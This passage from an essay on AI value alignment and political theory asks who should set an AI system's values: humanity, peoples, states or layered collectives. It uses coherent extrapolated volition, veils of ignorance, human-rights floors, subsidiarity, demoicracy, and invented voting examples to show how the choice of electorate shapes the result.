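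A duty to weigh people's interests does little for them if the developer alone judges whether it has met that duty. Brazilians could have a right to see the developer's rules for answering election questions and to challenge them before an independent body. Compensation, Goodin's last resort, could help people whom nobody thought to consult, and it doesn't require predicting whom a decision will affect, because claimants come forward after the harm. But money is a poor remedy for an election swung by a chatbot's errors, so people would need the right to challenge the rules well before the vote.

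## Humanity as a whole

Defining the collective as all human beings includes the foreigners whom a national electorate would leave out, and it removes the need to predict whom an AI system will affect. Developers often mention humanity when they describe their aims. But humanity has no parliament that could adopt a position, so anyone who wants AI to serve humanity needs another way to find out what people collectively want.

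### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considered a future AI far more capable than people, which might cause disaster by thoroughly pursuing a badly chosen goal. He proposed giving it the goal of working out, and acting on, what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together".

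The wiki of the online forum LessWrong illustrates extrapolation with a man named Fred. He wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows where the diamond is can infer that Fred would ask for box B if he knew too. The inference is easy because Fred lacks only one fact. It is far harder to predict what he would think about assisted dying after centuries of reading and argument.

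The proposal works roughly as follows:

1. The machine predicts what each living person would want under the improved conditions.
2. It records how uncertain each prediction is and whether the person's wishes conflict with one another.
3. It looks for coherence, which requires that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, that the predictions are clear, and that no strong opposition remains.
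4. It acts only where it finds coherence. It needs more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to stop something they would regret.
5. The extrapolated wishes can change the procedure itself, or replace the AI with a different program.

Coherence differs from a majority vote because it depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused wish held by 60%.

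Yudkowsky included all living humans partly because he didn't want programmers to hijack the future by building in their own values. He also wanted to give people less reason to fight over the first such AI. A country has less motive to sabotage a rival's AI if it expects that AI to serve everyone rather than only the rival.

Choosing humanity as a whole doesn't fully solve the boundary problem, because the group could be extended to the dead, future people and animals. The more than 100 billion people who have died would outnumber the living by more than ten to one, and no records survive from which to predict what most of them would want. Nobody can list future people, because who is born depends partly on what the machine does. Yudkowsky proposes starting with the living and letting their extrapolated wishes extend the group. If people would, after thinking it through, want chimpanzees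 to count, the machine would count them.

The philosopher Adrià Moret objected in 2023 that this leaves other sentient animals dependent on human goodwill, and argued for including them from the start. Women would be in a similar position if an all-male parliament had to decide whether they could vote. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) raises a similar problem about future people: an AI that follows present people's preferences will protect future people only as far as present people care about them, and present people probably care less about those in the distant future. Gabriel would instead base future people's protection on their own value.

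Even for living people, the machine would predict a decision without letting anyone make it. Nobody could check a prediction about centuries of imaginary debate, whereas Fred can open box B and see that his friend was right. Konya and colleagues' "will of humanity" at least stays closer to judgments people actually make. Human values may also fail to converge, which LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the main problems. The page also notes that Yudkowsky considered his paper obsolete almost as soon as he published it. He thought it had confused a procedure for starting such an AI with a description of a good place to live.

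### Gabriel's three routes to fair principles

Gabriel begins with people's disagreements about morality. Following the American philosopher John Rawls, he argues that even someone who had discovered the true morality could not convince everyone else by evidence and reason. Building that morality into powerful AI would therefore mean imposing it on others. He looks instead for principles that people with different beliefs could regard as fair, and describes three ways to find them.

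| Route | Who the parties are | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlapping consensus | Actual people from different moral traditions | Endorse the same principles, each for their own reasons |
| Veil of ignorance | Imaginary people who do not know their own beliefs or social position | Choose principles they could accept whoever they turn out to be |
| Social choice | Actual individuals, or possibly states | Supply views for a procedure to add up, or debate and vote |

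An overlapping consensus could exist within a single society, but Gabriel gives several reasons to look for a global one. Some societies widely support oppressive practices, and governing a territory does not give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. Decent groups with different ideas of right and wrong also come into conflict. And advanced AI may resemble the Internet, which kept much of its basic design even where governments tried to localise it.

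Human rights are his main candidate for such a consensus. Some people accept them because they think life is sacred, some because they see them as part of a contract between state and citizen, and some because they see them as a tested way to promote welfare. In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that thinkers from opposing schools could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

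Human rights against violence and interference have broad support but give an AI little guidance when neither is at issue. Rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so someone has to work out what they require of a chatbot.

Existing codes of AI ethics are weaker evidence of consensus. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents that found convergence on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The review also found that the documents interpreted these words differently, and that Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented. Companies produced the largest share of the documents.

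Gabriel thinks people behind a veil of ignorance would want AI to be safe and would rule out uses that benefit nobody. They would probably also want opportunities for human control. Since any of them might turn out to be poor, they might even insist that AI benefit the world's worst-off people. These are Gabriel's guesses about hypothetical people, who might accept different principles for a personal assistant than for a system that distributes welfare payments.

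Social choice relies on views that people hold. A system could combine these views continuously, but people's preferences are often inconsistent, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Gabriel notes that coherent extrapolated volition needs a rule of this kind too. A vote on principles after public discussion could give them a legitimacy that good arguments alone do not, but someone must decide whether individuals or states vote. If each state had one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, a citizen of Tuvalu would have more than 100,000 times the voting weight of a citizen of India.

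### A veil over individuals and a veil over peoples

Rawls invented the veil of ignorance in 1971 to choose principles for a single society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he applied it to relations between societies, this time with representatives of peoples behind it. A representative doesn't know the size of her people's territory or population, or how powerful her people are compared with others.

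The change can reverse the result. Suppose three peoples with 900, 90 and 10 members use the same AI system. They can share one value target, which will suit the largest of them, or each set their own at some extra cost. The table shows, on a scale of 10, how well each arrangement serves an average member of each people.

| Arrangement | People of 900 | People of 90 | People of 10 | Average over individuals | Average over peoples |
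| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One value target | 10 | 4 | 2 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| Separate value targets | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8.9 | 8.3 |

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) recounts how the economist John Harsanyi showed that someone who has an equal chance of being any person and maximises her expected well-being will choose as a utilitarian would. She would pick the single value target here, because she would probably belong to the largest people. Rawls's choosers guard against the worst outcome instead, so they would prefer separate targets even if they were choosing as individuals who didn't know which person they would be. Representatives of peoples would prefer separate targets whichever way they reasoned, because each is as likely to speak for the people of 10 as for the people of 900.

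But a veil of ignorance applied to peoples rather than individuals can hide inequality within a people. If the smallest people's own target scores 10 for its five men and 6 for its five women, the average is still 8. A chooser who might turn out to be one of the women would want guarantees against that people's rules, while a representative of the people as a whole has less reason to ask for them.

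Rawls's representatives accept the independence of peoples, a duty not to intervene, a duty to help societies that lack the means to govern themselves decently, and a short list of human rights. These rights include life, freedom from slavery, some liberty of conscience, and formal equality before the law. The list leaves out much of the Universal Declaration, such as the right to take part in free elections, because Rawls wanted liberal peoples to tolerate "decent" ones that consult their members without being democratic. The philosophers Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge argued that a global veil should cover individuals, who would demand limits on inequality between countries. Rawls replied that this would treat every non-liberal society as needing reform.

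A veil of ignorance over peoples, where representatives choose rules for AI without knowing which people they represent, supports a few common rules and leaves each people to choose the rest. This would suit the Sámi as a people, who would otherwise be a tiny minority. A Sámi dissenter, or a Saudi woman who wants legal advice that her country's officials dislike, has more to gain from a veil over individuals, where people choose without knowing who they will be.

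### Surveying the world

Developers have so far consulted actual people in much smaller numbers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec, and found that they largely agreed with it. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report on the survey, puts agreement at 80% and says the participants were originally from more than 50 countries.

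OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the Spec, the text that tells its models how to behave. It adopted only some of them, including changes to its guidance on political content, and released the data for others to study. Respondents had more influence than they would in most surveys, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to make.

The sample was small for representing the world's population. If 1,000 participants were spread across countries in proportion to population, about 177 would live in India, seven in Kenya and at most one in Denmark. People who moved abroad, for example from Lagos to London, also count towards the number of countries of origin, though their views may have changed since they moved.

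The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped run Anthropic's 2023 experiment, has since gathered public input in other countries. Each round of its Global Dialogues, which began in 2024, asks roughly a thousand people in some 70 countries about AI and lets them vote on one another's answers. In 2025, participants tended to trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives or the companies that make chatbots. This finding could reflect bad governments as much as good chatbots, and it doesn't show which rules a chatbot should follow. The Dialogues can inform developers, but participants do not write a constitution, and no developer has to change a model in response.

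Neuman considers whether a language model could stand in for humanity, since it has learned from people of many identities and has none of its own. He calls this a "view from everywhere". He also warns that training may just give models a calm institutional vocabulary that conceals disagreement. Such a model may sound fair to everyone but have learned mostly from people who write reports.

### Whether shared values are too abstract

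*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that aligning AI with the values of humanity is impossible at any useful level of detail. As the group grows, fewer preferences are shared by everyone in it. All that remains is a handful of words, such as "justice", "fairness" and "welfare", which are too vague to serve as a system's objectives.

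Even a rule that each person is very likely to accept will almost never be accepted by everyone in a large group. If each of 1,000 people independently has a 99% chance of accepting a rule, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. With eight billion people, it is practically zero. But unanimity is an odd standard, because no constitution or criminal code would meet it, and a rule that 99% of humanity accepted would have remarkable support.

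Some widely shared judgments are also specific. In the Moral Machine experiment (Awad et al., 2018), people from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Participants in most places preferred to save more lives and to save people over animals. They also tended to favour the young, but this preference was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries. The volunteers were not representative of their countries. Still, the results suggest that a hospital almost anywhere could defend saving more lives, but would need a local decision on whether to break ties in favour of the young.

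LaCroix's objection applies more strongly to goals than to prohibitions. "Promote human dignity" gives a triage system almost no guidance, but "do not help anyone traffic children" rules out particular requests. LaCroix says alignment is easier when a system has a narrow purpose and few people have a stake in it. A general assistant therefore can't get all its rules from humanity as a whole, though it could get some prohibitions from it.

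### A floor without a world demos

Small peoples have good reason to fear anything more ambitious. The Sámi are about 0.001% of humanity, so Anthropic's 2023 formula would not protect them in a worldwide vote. Even under coherent extrapolated volition, where a determined 10% might block a change, they would need many allies to do so.

Humanity also lacks the institutions that, on many accounts, make people a demos. The world has no elected legislature, few media that most people follow, and no executive that people could dismiss. UN General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations. Humanity is not yet a people by Stilz's test of willing political cooperation.

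A thin common floor is a set of limits that no collective may cross when it chooses the values AI systems should serve. Its defenders argue that such a floor does not require a single global political community. The prohibition of torture, for example, does not depend on a global vote, and victims would have a claim against torturers even if a majority approved. The floor also takes little power away from smaller groups, because it does not restrict most of their decisions.

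Human rights can set limits on AI systems, but somebody still has to interpret those limits. For example, no list of rights makes it obvious whether a chatbot may help the police find a teenager who has run away from an abusive home. States can take disputes about human rights to courts and treaty bodies, but for most AI systems the developer interprets the limits. This is a good reason to keep the list of limits short and to let outsiders challenge the developer's interpretation.

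Human rights would limit any collective that might set an AI system's values, whether a culture, a country, the users of a value profile or humanity as a whole. Article 1 of the 1966 human rights covenants recognizes a right to self-determination, so a worldwide majority could not vote to take control of Sámi affairs from the Sámi.

### When local values fall below the floor

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested whether less Western models more often give answers that violate human rights. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Five models answered the World Values Survey, and three models then judged whether each answer breached the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the judging models flagged it.

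People's values conflict across countries. In New Zealand, 91% of respondents said it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. A chatbot that matched the most common view in each country would answer a woman frightened of her husband differently in New Zealand than in Tajikistan.

The table gives the percentage of each model's answers that the judges counted as violations. It lists the models by how closely their answers tracked Western countries, from most to least.

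| Model | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration (South-East Asia) | Arab charter | African charter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were two to four percentage points more likely to violate human rights. That holds when they are compared with GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. But GPT-3.5 was about as WEIRD as GPT-4 and did almost exactly as badly as Qwen. Under all three regional charters, BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5. These results, from five models that also differ in age and ability, give little support to a general trade-off between cultural variety and human rights.

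The measure also misclassifies some answers. When GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that officials "fairly often" prevent opposition candidates from running, the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although the answer describes a wrong without approving of it. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand and, with an expert's help on disputed cases, found that the judges were right about 91% of the time. Most of the errors were on answers the two researchers had disagreed about, for instance over whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights. The test is therefore least reliable on the questions where a common floor would be most controversial.

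### Competence, accuracy, honesty and law

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that AI should aim at competence within strict limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A model may not break these limits to get a better result, and it should refuse if it can't help without breaking one. They would apply the limits even to an AI serving an extrapolated humanity. If idealised people approved of kind lies, an AI bound by these limits would still not tell such lies, whereas one that followed coherent extrapolated volition would.

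Above the floor, they allow wide variety. An AI system should adapt its language, manners and dietary assumptions to the user, as well as any advice that depends on how a culture balances family against career. They still forbid help with bribery, even where bribery is normal. Their examples come from rich countries as well as poor ones. For instance, 68% of Europeans agree that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

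Kazeev and Phan also want AI to reject hitting children, caste segregation and the persecution of gay people, even where most people support them. Their four standards do not clearly justify this. More than 130 jurisdictions allow parents to hit their children at home, and Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as competent help. An accurate, honest and lawful assistant could therefore explain the medical risks to a father and still help him hit his child. Kazeev and Phan mention further safety limits on lawful but harmful requests, but the four standards don't supply the moral basis those limits need. A child's right to be free from violence would supply it directly.

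### Whose floor it is

Critics say that any such floor presents one culture's morality as everybody's. Neuman notes that a model whose answers repeatedly appeal to rights, tolerance and equality may reflect cosmopolitan liberalism or its trainers' professional norms. Calling those answers unbiased would make "one historically situated morality" the standard for judging all the others. The political theorist Iris Marion Young similarly argued that impartiality can let a dominant group mistake its own viewpoint for a universal one.

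The history of human rights gives this criticism some support. Forty-eight states voted for the Universal Declaration in 1948, none voted against it and eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the Soviet Union. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. In 1947, the American Anthropological Association had warned that a declaration might express only the values of Western Europe and America.

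Kazeev and Phan reply that their standards differ from ordinary cultural values because each has an external test. A claim about vaccines can be checked against evidence in a way that a claim about proper gender roles cannot. This is a fair defence of accuracy but a weaker one of lawfulness, since a legal system can be predictable and still persecute people. It gives no support to equality, which critics and defenders of human rights mostly argue about.

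A better reply to the objection that human rights are Western is that people elsewhere use them against their own governments and communities. Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate, had "all men" changed to "all human beings" in the first article of the Universal Declaration. Anti-colonial movements used the language of rights against European empires. A Tajik woman who says her husband has no right to beat her is no less Tajik because she is in the minority, and dismissing her view as Western would let the majority define her culture. The origin of a principle also doesn't show whether it is right.

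Even so, agreement shrinks as the list of rights grows. The ASEAN declaration says that governments must consider rights in their national and regional context. The African charter gives rights to peoples as well as individuals, and the Arab charter refers to Islamic law on the position of women. All three condemn slavery and torture, but they agree much less on leaving a religion or on same-sex relationships. A minimum standard limited to the rights nearly everyone accepts would fail some of the people who most need protection, but expanding it to cover them would mean it no longer reflected a global consensus.

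A developer who chooses the fuller floor should therefore defend it as a moral position, not present it as humanity's judgment. The developer should also ask no more of users than is needed to protect people. Suppose a husband asks a chatbot to help him secretly track his wife's phone because a man should always know where his wife is. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM both agreed with that statement about husbands in Zhou and colleagues' test. The chatbot can refuse whether he lives in Nairobi or Auckland, because the request threatens another person's freedom. It can still accurately describe what people in Kenya think about marriage, and it doesn't need to make him profess a different view before helping him with something unrelated, such as his taxes.

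## Dividing the decision among several collectives

A global minimum standard can stop a chatbot from helping a husband track his wife's phone, but it doesn't settle how the chatbot should advise a woman who is deciding whether to marry. Someone has to choose the default advice, and different collectives may choose differently. Several collectives could also divide the decisions, with each making the ones it is suited to make.

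### An invented vote on marriage advice

Suppose 100 people use the same assistant and must choose its default advice about marriage. They can choose option D, which stresses duty to one's family, or option C, which stresses personal choice. They live in three regions and belong to two cultures, A and B. The numbers are invented.

| Region | Culture A | Culture B | Whole region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
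| North | 3 D, 12 C | 30 D, 5 C | 33 D, 17 C |
| South | 4 D, 16 C | 8 D, 2 C | 12 D, 18 C |
| East | 3 D, 11 C | 5 D, 1 C | 8 D, 12 C |
| All regions | 10 D, 39 C | 43 D, 8 C | 53 D, 47 C |

Everyone keeps the same opinion throughout, and only the unit changes.

| Who decides | Result | People overruled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 people together | D for everyone | 47 |
| One vote per region, binding everyone | C for everyone | 53 |
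| Each region for itself | D in the North, C in the South and East | 37 |
| Each culture for itself | C for culture A, D for culture B | 18 |
| Each individual | Everyone gets their own choice | 0 |
| South and East only, if the decision affects nobody else | C | 20 of 50 |

The number of people overruled is a poor basis for choosing an arrangement, because it favours smaller units whatever the subject. Splitting a group into parts that each decide by majority can never increase that number. A part that agrees with the original decision keeps it, while in a part that disagrees, the decision now overrules the minority instead of the majority. Minimising the number would therefore leave every decision to the individual, even on matters such as triage that need a common rule.

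The test also lets anyone draw the groups around opinions. If the 53 supporters of D formed one unit and the 47 supporters of C another, nobody would be overruled, though the members of each unit might have nothing else in common. A headcount also doesn't measure how much people have at stake. Separate votes by culture overrule only eight members of culture B, but these may be the people whose families are pressing them hardest to marry. The low figure for the South and East depends on leaving the North out of the count. If northerners also had to live with C, 33 more people would be overruled, for a total of 53.

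Separate votes by culture work well in this example because the invented cultures disagree so sharply. About 41% of the variation in opinion lies between them, whereas Desmet and his co-authors typically found 1% or 2% between ethnic groups. Suppose instead that culture A has 23 people for D and 26 for C, and culture B has 30 for D and 21 for C. The total is still 53 to 47 for D, but separate votes would now overrule 44 people, only three fewer than a single vote. If both cultures had a majority for D, separate votes would make no difference.

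### The Singapore proposal

The Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), an international meeting of experts, proposed dividing the decision by subject. SCAI's *Values & Norms To Align AI* treats the choice of values for AI as an ordinary problem of collective decision-making and gives different collectives different layers:

- **The world** sets minimal norms, much as it has agreed on certain basic human rights. It decides which highly capable systems nobody should be able to produce, and the least that anyone may expect of an AI system's behaviour.
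- **States, or bodies such as the European Union,** set fuller norms. States affirm the same basic human rights in principle but take different approaches to civil and political rights, and they could differ about AI in the same way.
- **Individuals, smaller groups and companies** choose the rest, within those limits. They decide how they want a system to behave beyond the minimum.

SCAI compares the last layer to personal virtue. Obeying the law and respecting human rights isn't enough to make someone a good person, since people also value honesty, loyalty and love. Similarly, an AI system could follow every global and national rule and still give cold or useless advice about marriage.

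Most of what users notice about an assistant would therefore belong to the local layer, where SCAI puts companies alongside individuals and communities. SCAI has no rule for disputes among them, so the company that builds the system will usually choose first. The proposal also has no obvious place for the Sámi. They are a smaller group under national rules in each of four states, so a joint Sámi value target would have to fit the rules of all four.

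Other layered schemes divide the middle levels differently. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts universal ethics at the top, nations, industries and cultures on the next level, and organisations below them, with higher levels constraining lower ones. Because nations and cultures share a level, this ordering can't settle a disagreement between Norway and the Sámi. Zeng and colleagues also hold that the initial design of a very general system needs to follow only universal values. An assistant designed this way would have no agreed default on marriage, but it would still have to respond when a user asked about it.

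Zeng and colleagues leave out individuals' values, but *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) includes them. It recommends a universal floor, local norms for interaction, and personal settings within those bounds. It also warns developers to treat findings about a population as hypotheses about an individual user. In the invented example, an assistant that assumed every member of culture B wanted D would be wrong about 8 people in 51.

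### Subsidiarity

A layered scheme needs a rule for deciding which layer makes which decisions. Many political systems use subsidiarity, which favours the smaller unit unless there is a good reason to move a decision upwards. In *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle in the EU and Canada*, Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli (2015) define a principle of subsidiarity more broadly, as one that regulates how a political order allocates or uses authority between a centre and its sub-units.

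The European Union's version applies outside the areas where only the Union may legislate, and it has two tests. The Union may act only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve an aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. A ban on chatbots that explain how to build bombs would probably pass both tests, because people in one country can use instructions from a chatbot in another, but a rule on how formally a chatbot addresses grandparents would fail both.

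Da Silva, in *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers*, doubts that the principle of subsidiarity can settle much by itself. He distinguishes what makes a group a candidate for authority from what determines which powers it should have. If a province and a city both have a claim to control language policy because both have a right to self-determination, that right cannot also explain which of them should get the power.

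This distinction exposes a gap in most theories of peoples. Margalit and Raz explain what makes a group an encompassing group, and Stilz explains when political cooperation gives a group an interest in governing itself. A developer can't use either account to decide whether the Sámi, Norway or the city of Tromsø should set a chatbot's default on marriage, because all three could be candidates.

Subsidiarity is a principle for dividing authority among collectives. As Da Silva describes it, authority should presumptively go to the body that represents the people most affected and can deal with the problem. He argues that on many subjects the principle gives no guidance until someone weighs the interests behind it, and that this weighing, rather than the principle, then determines who should have authority.

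Marriage advice illustrates his objection. The woman who asks is the person most affected, but her parents also have a stake, and so does a small culture whose survival depends partly on whom its members marry. Subsidiarity presumably favours letting her choose her own settings, but it doesn't determine who should set the default for the many users who never open the settings menu. It is much less helpful on disputed matters like this than on bombs and forms of address, where its answers are clear but hardly anyone needed a principle to reach them.

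### Demoicracy

Even under subsidiarity, some matters have to be decided jointly. Nicolaïdis (2013), in *The Idea of European Demoicracy*, describes how several peoples might do this without becoming one people. In a demoicracy (from *demoi*, the plural of *demos*), peoples "govern together but not as one". Nicolaïdis contrasts this with a union of sovereign states and with a federal European state, both of which are based on the assumption that democracy needs a single demos.

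Her account rests largely on two norms. Under non-domination, no larger people may subjugate a smaller one, and no permanent majority may capture the common institutions to rule everyone else. Under mutual recognition, peoples open their political systems to one another and accept each other's institutions and traditions, without merging them.

Cheneval, Lavenex and Schimmelfennig (2015) turn the idea into rules in *Demoi-cracy in the European Union*. Each people decides whether to join or leave, and the basic rules change only if every people agrees. Peoples may delegate powers to common institutions but always keep the right to take them back. Ordinary laws can pass by majority, but citizens and peoples must have equal rights in making them. The European Union roughly does this with two chambers, the European Parliament for citizens and the Council for member states.

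Peoples can also cooperate without making common laws. Cheneval and colleagues describe three methods, which could apply to school chatbots as follows, starting with the one that leaves each country the most freedom:

1. **Non-discrimination.** Denmark writes its own rules for school chatbots and applies them equally to developers from every member state.
2. **Open coordination.** The member states agree on a goal, such as fewer harmful answers to children. They compare results and adjust their own rules voluntarily.
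3. **Mutual recognition.** Denmark keeps its rules for Danish developers but must admit a chatbot that meets Poland's.

Cheneval and colleagues warn that under mutual recognition, foreign rules may crowd out domestic ones through the market. If a Polish chatbot were cheaper than a Danish one, Danish schools might teach with Polish defaults that no Danish body had chosen.

Demoicracy also leaves open which groups count as peoples. Nicolaïdis suggests that a group may qualify if its citizens see certain institutions as the centre of their democratic life, and asks whether there is room for people who identify with several peoples or none. States may not welcome every group that could qualify. Bellamy, in *A European Association of Democratic States*, observes that national minorities demand devolution or secession for reasons similar to those of people who fear losing national control to the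 European Parliament. The Sámi parliaments could use this reasoning to ask for a seat beside Norway, Sweden and Finland.

Nicolaïdis is agnostic about whether the idea would work outside Europe, because the Union grew out of unusual circumstances in which nation-states set out together to tame their own nationalism while a stronger ally protected them. She also thinks that presenting Europe as a model for the world recalls the "standards of civilization" of its imperial era. Even within the Union, Cheneval and colleagues found little sign that citizens or political elites think in these terms, and they call the Union a demoicracy without "demoi-crats". A worldwide demoicracy for AI would start with even less support.

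### One request through the layers

Suppose the three invented regions form one country. A 19-year-old woman from culture B, who lives in the South, tells the assistant that her parents have found her a husband and asks how she should answer them.

1. **The global floor.** The Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the free and full consent of both spouses. The assistant tells her that she may refuse, and it would not help her parents force her.
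2. **The country's rules.** The assistant explains the law on forced marriage. Parliament also requires it to give a helpline number when a user describes pressure to marry.
3. **Culture B's default.** Its members voted for D, so the assistant suggests hearing her parents out and perhaps asking a trusted aunt to speak for her.
4. **Her own settings.** She can tell the assistant to stress personal choice instead.

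Each layer adds something and none contradicts another. Now suppose culture B also forbids the assistant to refer family matters to outsiders, which conflicts with the country's helpline requirement. Under SCAI's proposal, smaller groups choose only within the limits the country sets, so the country's rule prevails and the woman gets the number. That seems right, because she needs the number to call the helpline and can ignore it if she doesn't need help.

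A harder conflict arises if parliament, following the 53 to 47 majority, orders every assistant to stress family duty. Members of culture A reply that marriage advice is a cultural matter, which parliament shouldn't decide. Ranking the layers doesn't resolve this, because the two sides disagree about which layer the matter belongs to. If the country wins every such dispute, the cultures control only what parliament hasn't yet chosen to regulate.

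### Who assigns matters to layers

German lawyers call the power to decide who has which powers *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. Political systems differ in who holds it. The table draws on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) and on Cheneval and colleagues.

| Arrangement | Who can change the division of powers | What happens to culture A's claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unitary state that has devolved some powers | The central legislature alone | Parliament can overrule it at will |
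| Federation | Neither level alone | A court decides what the constitution means |
| Confederation | The members, who delegate powers and may usually leave | Culture A can refuse to hand the matter over |
| Demoicracy | All the peoples together | The existing division stands until every people agrees to change it |

The last three rows apply only if the system already recognises culture A as a unit, and culture A would first have to gain that recognition. A court does not guarantee balance either. According to the encyclopedia, federations often become more centralised because a federal court interprets the limits of each level's authority.

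AI systems today mostly resemble the unitary state. OpenAI lets a localised version of ChatGPT override its lowest level of rules, but OpenAI decides which rules are at that level and can move them in the next revision. Countries and communities would have more secure powers if a law or contract fixed the division of powers and an outside body interpreted it. A developer might reasonably want an exception for emergencies, such as a newly discovered way to extract dangerous information from a local version. It should have to justify each use of the exception to that body afterwards, because otherwise it could claim emergencies too often.

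Nicolaïdis reports that some constitutional scholars would leave open whether European or national courts have the final word, so that neither side can dominate the other. Courts can leave the question unsettled for years, partly because judges on both sides have reasons to avoid a direct clash. An assistant, however, has to answer the woman tonight. It could give her the advice of both parliament and culture A and say where each comes from, but it would still need some way to decide which to put first and what to say if she asks for a single recommendation.

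The right to leave can protect a group from a division it dislikes only if the group can manage alone. Cheneval and colleagues warn that demoicracy loses its substance if the centre gathers so many powers and resources that the peoples can no longer use their rights. A people that has built its schools and clinics around a shared AI model, and has neither the model weights nor the staff to run another, has little real power to withdraw.

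### Equal persons or equal peoples

Any joint body also needs a rule for weighting its members. In the invented vote, D wins by 53 to 47 if each person gets one vote, but C wins by two regions to one if each region gets one vote, because the size of the North's majority for D no longer matters.

Giving each person an equal vote treats a northerner and an easterner alike, whereas giving each region one vote gives each easterner two and a half times the weight of a northerner. But a small people with distinctive views may be outvoted every time if each person has an equal vote. Giving each people an equal vote protects it from that, as long as the other peoples don't all vote together.

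Demoicracy would require a majority of persons and a majority of peoples. In the example, neither option has both majorities, so the existing default would remain. If the developer wrote that default, a rule meant to balance persons and peoples would leave the developer's choice in place. A joint body could avoid this by agreeing in advance that if it deadlocks, the assistant must ask each user which advice she wants.

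Degressive proportionality is a compromise in which larger units get more seats in total but fewer per person. Germany has 96 seats in the European Parliament and Malta has 6, although Germany has about 150 times as many people. Each Maltese resident therefore has roughly nine times as much representation as a German resident.

Suppose a 21-member council decides on the marriage default, and each region divides its seats between D and C in proportion to its votes for each.

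| Seats for North, South and East | Seats for D | Seats for C | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9, 7 and 5 | 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |
| 8, 7 and 6 | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 | 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 | C |

Both allocations are degressively proportional, but moving one seat from the North to the East changes the result. The compromise therefore limits the possible weightings but does not settle a close vote.

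The weighting could reasonably depend on the decision. When a change would take powers away from peoples, each people has a strong claim to an equal vote or even a veto. Equal votes for persons are easier to defend when a rule affects individuals in much the same way wherever they live, as a rule about fraud might. The case for equal votes among peoples also depends on each vote being cast by someone who answers to that people's members. Cheneval and colleagues design their rules for democratic states, but in a worldwide body, many votes would belong to governments that residents cannot remove.

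### Choosing the voters to get the result

People who know roughly how each group will vote can choose rules that produce the result they want. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, identifies three decisions behind any attempt to give an AI system society's values: who counts, how to find out what they value, and how to combine the answers. As with the boundary problem, designers cannot use society's values to make these decisions, because the decisions determine which values count as society's.

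Baum points out that several answers may be ethically defensible, so a designer can choose one of them for a bad reason. A designer who wants D could poll all 100 people, arguing that everyone counts equally. One who wants C could give each region a vote, arguing that regions are equals, or exclude the North, arguing that the decision doesn't affect it. Outsiders might never learn the designer's real motive.

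A group can also change the result by redrawing the units. If regions have equal votes, the North could divide itself into three regions with a majority for D in each, and D would then win by three to two. Baum compares such moves to gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one side. He also notes that US political parties' positions on statehood for the District of Columbia, and earlier for Alaska and Hawaii, have coincided with their own interests. In a layered scheme, someone who expects to lose in parliament can also argue that the matter belongs to the cultures, and someone who expects to lose among the cultures can argue that it belongs to parliament.

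Other manipulation happens after the rules are fixed. Baum's examples range from telling opponents the wrong election day to forced sterilisation and killing. If AI systems ever counted as members of society, their owners could gain votes by copying them. But Baum doesn't condemn every attempt to change who counts, since the campaign for women's suffrage was such an attempt. Telling good changes from bad ones requires an ethical standard that doesn't come from adding up society's values.

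A developer could at least settle on an electorate before learning how it would vote, and then publish what the alternative electorates would have chosen. If D had won with every electorate, the dispute over who should decide would have had little effect on this default. Since the results differ, the developer would have to defend its choice of electorate openly.

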